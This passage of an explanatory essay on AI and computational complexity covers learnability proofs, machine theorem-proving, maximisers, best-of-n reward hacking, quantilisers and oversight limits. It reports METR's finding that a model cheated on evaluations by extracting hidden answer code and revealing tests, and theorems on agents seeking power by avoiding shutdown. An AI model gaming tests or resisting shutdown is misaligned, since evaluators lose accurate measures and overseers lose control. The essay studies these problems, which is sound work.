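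Guerzhoy shows that we could replace human behaviour in the proof with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, without changing any step. If the proof were sound, no fast method could learn to classify those photographs, but a neural network learned to do so in 2012. The proof would also rule out learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is trivial. He compares the error to calling a particular formula intractable because SAT is NP-complete, when the formula might be an easy 2-SAT instance.

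The objection succeeds. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that some program of limited size produces human-like behaviour. If that program is reasonably short, one very fast "learning method" is to ignore the data and print it. Nobody knows what to print, but the theorem is only about whether a fast method exists. The proof can rule out such methods only by requiring success on many different distributions, so it cannot apply to human behaviour alone.

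Van Rooij and colleagues offer the beginnings of an answer by stressing that human abilities are open-ended and that a person with pen and paper can in principle compute anything a computer can. Human behaviour might therefore include functions that are hard to learn, such as cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data beyond recognition.

Guerzhoy considers this repair and finds several obstacles. People need written steps for long calculations, and learning may become easy if the data include those steps. Removing them makes the problem artificial. Nobody would expect an AI to predict a message that a person has encoded with a secret random key. The algorithms that people carry out may also appear in the training data as code. A repaired proof would have to show that the unlearnable part of human behaviour matters.

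Van Rooij and colleagues also claim that their result is a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because they gave Dr Ingenia such favourable conditions. This doesn't follow, because although perfect data make the task easier, requiring success on every samplable distribution may make it much harder than requiring success only on human behaviour.

None of this proves that training on data will produce human-level AI, as Guerzhoy acknowledges. A valid impossibility proof would have to define "human-like" mathematically and account for inductive bias, a learning method's built-in preference for some patterns over others. For example, the network that learned ImageNet applied the same small filters across the whole picture, which suits photographs. Gradient descent fails to learn a hidden parity, but nobody has shown that human behaviour depends on anything similar.

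*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) adds an argument from evolution. If people are the result of a physical process, and no physical process can produce them tractably unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Guerzhoy thinks assuming P ≠ NP in this debate may therefore beg the question. But evolution produced one result, and intractability describes how the work grows with problem size. Evolution also had no record of human behaviour to imitate, so its success doesn't show that Dr Ingenia's task is easy.

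Guerzhoy's paper also classifies other arguments for doubting language models. Many are claims that models cannot learn something from a feasible amount of data, even when they sound like claims about what computers can do in principle. He finds that even the arguments precise enough to state formally are far from proof.

### Protein folding and proof search

Naam gave protein folding as an example of a problem that can be exponentially hard. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding the shape with the lowest energy is NP-hard even in simplified models where the chain lies on a grid. Yet in a blind test in 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures with a median score of 92.4 out of 100, and for many proteins its accuracy was close to that of laboratory experiments.

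AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape without searching for the one with the lowest energy. It learned from about 170,000 known structures, and it compares each protein with related ones in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together across species, they are probably in contact. Natural proteins are also far from the worst case, because evolution favours chains that fold reliably, while an arbitrary chain may have no stable shape. AlphaFold 2 does less well on proteins with few known relatives, and it cannot give a single correct shape for flexible regions that don't have one.

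The difficulty of mathematical proof looks harder to dismiss, because mathematicians choose open questions that other people have already failed to answer. Finding a proof is also hard in a formal sense. If proofs use an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of 1,000 symbols to check, and deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most a given length is NP-complete in ordinary proof systems. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that if proofs can be any length, no algorithm can always decide whether a statement follows from given axioms.

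The philosophers Dean and Naibo, in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*, infer that important open questions will remain difficult for AI. They cite 1970s work by Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin on statements about whole numbers that involve addition but not multiplication. An algorithm can decide all such statements, but for some fairly short ones it would take longer than any machine could run.

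The record seemed to support Dean and Naibo's argument when they wrote, around the middle of 2025. They found that automated methods had mostly succeeded through something close to brute force, on statements that a search could confirm by finding one example. No finite number of examples can prove a statement like Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and they knew of no significant open question of this form that a machine had settled. They accepted that enough successes on questions mathematicians care about would make their argument obsolete, however hard the general problem is.

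The proofs that OpenAI and Anthropic released in the autumn of 2026 may be such successes. The Unique Games Conjecture and Valiant's conjecture both cover infinitely many cases, so no search through examples could confirm either. If independent experts accept these proofs, machines will have settled significant questions of the kind Dean and Naibo thought out of reach.

Models' success at solving mathematical problems would not affect the hardness theorems, because those theorems are about all statements and mathematicians ask about very few. People tend to work on questions that connect to existing theory, and a prover can use those connections to avoid most of the search. We can't use a list of solved problems to estimate how common such shortcuts are, because it leaves out the problems on which the models failed. Fischer and Rabin's theorem still guarantees that some short, true statements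 about addition have only proofs that are too long for any person or machine to write down.

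## Does an AI's objective matter if the AI cannot maximise it?

No machine can find every proof or the best action in every situation. Yet one of the best-known arguments about AI risk concerns an agent that seems to choose the best action every time. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example, a superintelligent AI has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it turns everything within reach into paperclips, including people. If no such agent can exist, an AI's objective might not seem worth worrying about.

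### What counts as a maximiser

The word "maximiser" covers systems that work in different ways. Some are maximisers only in the sense that training selected them for a high score. For example, when a network is trained to label photographs, gradient descent adjusts its weights to reduce the training error. The finished network computes its formula once for each photograph, without calculating the error or comparing options.

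Other systems search while they run. A chess program uses its objective to choose every move, but scores only the positions it examines. A system can also combine training and search, as when a trained language model writes several answers and a program picks the one with the highest score.

An ideal agent, such as AIXI, always takes the action with the highest expected value. Intractability rules out only this kind of maximiser, and only on hard problems. Planning cables between villages is an easier problem, so a program can find the optimum every time.

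Whether a system uses its objective to choose actions or was only selected by it in training matters when we try to predict its behaviour. If we know which positions a chess program's scoring rule favours, we can expect the program to head for them even in an unusual game. For a system selected by training, we learn from the score only which behaviour did well in training. Suppose a delivery robot earns points for reaching the depot, and during training a white line always leads there. A robot that plans routes to the depot and one that follows white lines will earn the same points, so we can tell them apart only when a line leads somewhere else.

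### The argument from infeasible maximisers

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that catastrophe scenarios built on a strict maximiser are implausible because such an agent would have to compare every possible sequence of steps. A chess game with 30 legal moves at each of 60 turns can go in 30⁶⁰ (about 4 × 10⁸⁸) ways. A 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. In the real world, there is no limit to what could happen next. A paperclip maximiser trying to remove every obstacle would have to plan for hurricanes, rust, termites and sunspots, and for conflicts between its plans. Replacing wood with metal, for example, stops the termites but increases the risk of rust. Heylighen concludes that such an AI is "astronomically unlikely" to become able to exterminate humanity.

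These counts are correct for a system that checks every sequence, but a problem with many options can still be easy to solve, as the spanning trees showed. Chess programs win without knowing the best move, because their moves only have to be better than their opponents'. Companies open factories without planning for every obstacle, and an agent that wanted money or computing power could also deal with problems such as rust as they appeared. To do harm, an agent has to pursue a goal well enough to overcome whatever resistance it meets, which may take far less than an optimal plan.

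Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli prove a related point in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). Earlier theorems had shown that, in some settings, the optimal policy for most goals keeps many options open, for instance by avoiding shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli find the same tendency in many procedures that aren't optimal, as long as changing the goal can redirect them from one outcome to another. Their result is about most possible goals and doesn't establish which goals training produces.

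Heylighen also makes an argument that doesn't depend on complexity. Language models avoid the combinatorial explosion because they have learned from human text which next steps are plausible. He thinks they absorb human values in the same way, so a model's design for a paperclip factory would never include human flesh as a raw material. This is an empirical claim about training, and it is more convincing for a model that only imitates text than for one also trained to earn a high score. Such training makes any step that raises the score more likely, even one that no human author would have written. Heylighen himself warns that the harder a system maximises one measure, the more likely it is to exploit loopholes in it.

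Others think a strict maximiser would be dangerous because it is so competent. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, because the objective only approximates what its designer wants. In their example, a robot that takes its actions from a random, untrained network falls over and lies there, whereas a superintelligent robot that maximises a random objective may rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

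Marklund and colleagues' theorem describes an ideal agent that knows its environment and chooses a policy that maximises the proxy objective exactly. Such an agent could not exist in general. But they also show that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount averts the catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. Intractability does limit capabilities, but the amount depends on how hard the agent's problems are, and we have no reason to expect it to be the right amount for safety.

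### Choosing the best of n

We can measure the effects of limited optimisation with best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n answers to the same question, a program called a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The second column of this table shows how many standard deviations the best score lies above the mean on average, assuming the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

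| Answers (n) | Expected best score | Divergence from the original model | True value with a faulty scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.40 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.62 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.91 | −0.7 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 8.21 | −3.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 12.82 | −3.0 |

Going from 10 answers to 100 adds almost one standard deviation, but the next two tenfold increases add only 0.73 and 0.61. Doubling the gain that 1,000 answers give would take more than ten billion answers.

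The third column gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the model's answers from their original distribution. To calculate it, let u be the share of the model's possible answers that score below a given one. All n answers fall below u with probability uⁿ, so selection makes an answer at u about nuⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers. That is ln n plus n − 1 times the average of ln u, which is −1/n. So

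divergence = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This is exact if no two answers have the same score or the same wording. The divergence can be smaller when the model repeats itself, and it is zero for every n if the model always gives the same answer. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes an estimate that accounts for how likely each answer was before selection.

The last column shows how soon a proxy objective can fail. Suppose the reward model scores 999 in 1,000 answers perfectly. The remaining answer exploits a fault that earns it the top score, although its true value is three standard deviations below average. With 10 answers, there is a 1% chance that one exploits the fault. With 100, the chance is about 10%, but the benefit of having more ordinary answers to choose from still outweighs the risk. With 1,000, the chance is 63%, and the user would be better off on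 average with the model's first answer.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that under fairly general conditions, the average true value changes direction at most once as n grows. If it rises and then falls, they call the peak the hacking threshold. They compare the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. One of their remedies is to pick each answer with a probability proportional to e^(λ × score) instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. But finding the best λ or n requires knowing the true value of some of the answers.

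Best-of-n takes a lot of computation to optimise because each answer is a fresh attempt. In reinforcement learning, a form of training that adjusts the weights to favour high-scoring answers, each step builds on the last. Best-of-n would need about 10²² samples to reach a divergence of 50, while training can reach it with far less computation. The amount of computation that sampling requires therefore doesn't protect us from a faulty objective.

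### What experiments have found

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in language models. They used one reward model as a stand-in for human judges and trained other reward models to imitate it. As they optimised harder against an imitation, the score from the original first rose and then fell. A follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), gives their law as

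R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where R is the gain in the original's score, d is the square root of the divergence, and α and β depend on the size of the imitation and its training data. The gain peaks when log d = α/β − 1. The follow-up found that the same law fits models trained directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. A proxy can therefore fail even when no part of the system calculates a score and searches for the highest one.

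In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) later tested best-of-n on questions with known answers. On school maths problems, a small language model's accuracy peaked at 79.3% but fell to 71.5% when the reward model chose among 512 answers. On harder reasoning problems, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

Yu and colleagues reduced the damage with a method they call caution. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers to maths problems. This network makes larger errors on unusual answers, so they subtracted its error from each answer's score. With 512 answers to choose from, accuracy was 81.1% on the maths problems and 11.0% on the harder set. Choosing the answer with the smallest prediction error, without using the reward model's scores, raised accuracy on the harder set to 22.1%.

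How much optimisation is worthwhile depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, assume that the true values of answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. They prove that a divergence of K can raise the average true value by at most σ√(2K). For the best of 1,000 answers, this limit is 3.44σ, slightly above the 3.24σ gain from a perfect scorer.

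The amount of training data also limits the gain. Reward models usually learn from people's judgements of which of two answers is better. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and, under these assumptions, give no information about any others. If a share p of all answers is relevant to a given question, the gain is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), however hard the system optimises. The gain grows roughly with the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller. Once data are the limit, doubling the gain requires raising M to about its fourth power, such as from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion.

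Real reward models generalise from one answer to others, so the assumption of independence is unrealistic. Aouad and colleagues tested their law by using a model with 70 billion weights in place of human judges and training smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The law still explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance.

Tests of an AI's abilities are also proxies, and a model can raise its score by exploiting them. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in other cases it hid code in its submissions to reveal the tests.

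METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours when it counted these attempts as failures, more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours when it left them out (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours). It doesn't consider any of these figures robust. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, but notes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

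We can't tell from the result whether GPT-5.6 Sol was pursuing a high score as a goal or had learned a habit of exploiting tests in training. Either way, it found loopholes without being an ideal agent. The result is also evidence against relying on human text to make a model unlikely to take harmful or dishonest steps.

### Designs that optimise less

If pushing a proxy too far causes trouble, an AI that stops earlier could be safer. A satisficer, like Simon's house seller, stops once it finds an option that is good enough. Suppose a satisficer draws answers at random in our example with the faulty scorer. If it accepts any score at least two standard deviations above the mean, about 4% of the answers it accepts exploit the fault, and the share rises to 43% if it requires three standard deviations.

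Even a low standard offers little protection if the satisficer generates its options in some other way, because the first option that meets the standard might be harmful. The standard can also be more demanding than it sounds. An agent that has to be almost certain it has made 1,000 paperclips could keep using resources to recount them.

In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser, which draws its options from a base distribution of actions that people trust, such as what careful employees do in the same job. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their original probabilities. With q = 1%, an action in the top 1% becomes 100 times as likely as in the base distribution, and all other actions become impossible.

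No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was, so the expected harm of any kind is also at most 1/q times its original level. If the employees cause a disaster once in a million actions, a quantiliser with q = 1% does so at most once in 10,000. This limit holds even if nobody knows in advance which actions are disastrous. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples that contains a single rotten apple.

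In our example, the answers that exploit the fault make up a tenth of the top 1%. A quantiliser with q = 1% would therefore pick one of them 10% of the time, and the average true value of its answers would be about 2.1. Unlike best-of-n, it wouldn't get worse if it could examine more answers. But with q = 0.1%, it would pick only answers that exploit the fault.

Limiting the KL divergence is a more common safeguard in training than quantilising, but it protects much less against rare disasters. A quantiliser with q = 1% has a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6. Another policy with the same divergence could raise the chance of a one-in-a-million disaster to 38%, because a limit on the divergence constrains only an average over all actions.

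Quantilisers have several known weaknesses. *Embedded Agency* raises the problem of where trusted distributions would come from. Employees' records contain mistakes, and there are no records for jobs that nobody has done. A quantiliser also can't do much better than its base distribution. If only one in a billion of the employees' ideas would solve a problem, q has to be about one in a billion to make the solution likely, and the guarantee is then almost worthless. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which applies quantilisation to agents that learn from rewards, leaves open how an agent could adjust its threshold as it learns.

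The guarantee also weakens quickly if the agent quantilises each step separately. Suppose a disaster requires five steps, and an employee would take each 1% of the time. The employee would take all five only once in ten billion attempts. But if the proxy ranks each step highest, a quantiliser with q = 1% takes all five every time. It can avoid this by ranking complete plans instead of single steps, but then it needs a trusted distribution over them.

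### The limits of oversight

The people who set objectives and check results also have limited time and information. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies how much N agents, some human and some AI, have to communicate to agree on M objectives. Each objective gives every possible situation a value between 0 and 1, and each agent has its own information about which situation is the actual one. The agents agree if, for each objective and each pair of agents, the pair's estimates of its value differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ.

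Nayebi proves that in some cases, every method of reaching agreement needs at least on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits of communication. The proof allows the agents to be perfectly rational and to have unlimited computing power. Their messages always arrive intact, and no outside adversary interferes. Faster computers would therefore not remove this cost. But the theorem guarantees only that some combinations of objectives and starting beliefs are this costly, and others may be much easier.

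For 10 agents, 100 objectives and ε = 0.001, the formula gives about 100,000 bits, or 12 kilobytes. Even if the true constant were many times larger, that much data would be easy to send. The amount of communication becomes prohibitive only with an enormous number of objectives or agents, for instance if every possible situation needs its own objective. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable and that developers should agree on a short list. The advice is sensible, but the theorem doesn't establish how many separate objectives human values would require.

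Some methods of reaching agreement face a higher bound. If no bit of a message can shift the probabilities by more than a fixed factor, and the agents first have to reconcile their starting beliefs in a standard way, the requirement rises to the order of

M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε)),

where D is the number of possible situations and ν, between 0 and 1, measures how far apart the agents' beliefs are at the start. If 100 yes-or-no facts describe a situation, D is 2¹⁰⁰, and the agents could never finish unless their starting beliefs were almost identical. Agreement also doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since people and AI systems can agree on estimates that are wrong.

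Nayebi also warns that when there are very many possible situations, overseers who check a limited sample will miss rare but harmful ones, and recommends concentrating on the cases that matter most for safety. Suppose one answer in a million exploits a fault in the reward model. Reviewers who read 10,000 typical answers have a 1% chance of seeing one. But a system that picks the highest-scoring of a million answers to each question would show users such an answer 63% of the time. Reviewers who read these selected answers instead would probably find the fault within a few questions, if they could recognise it.
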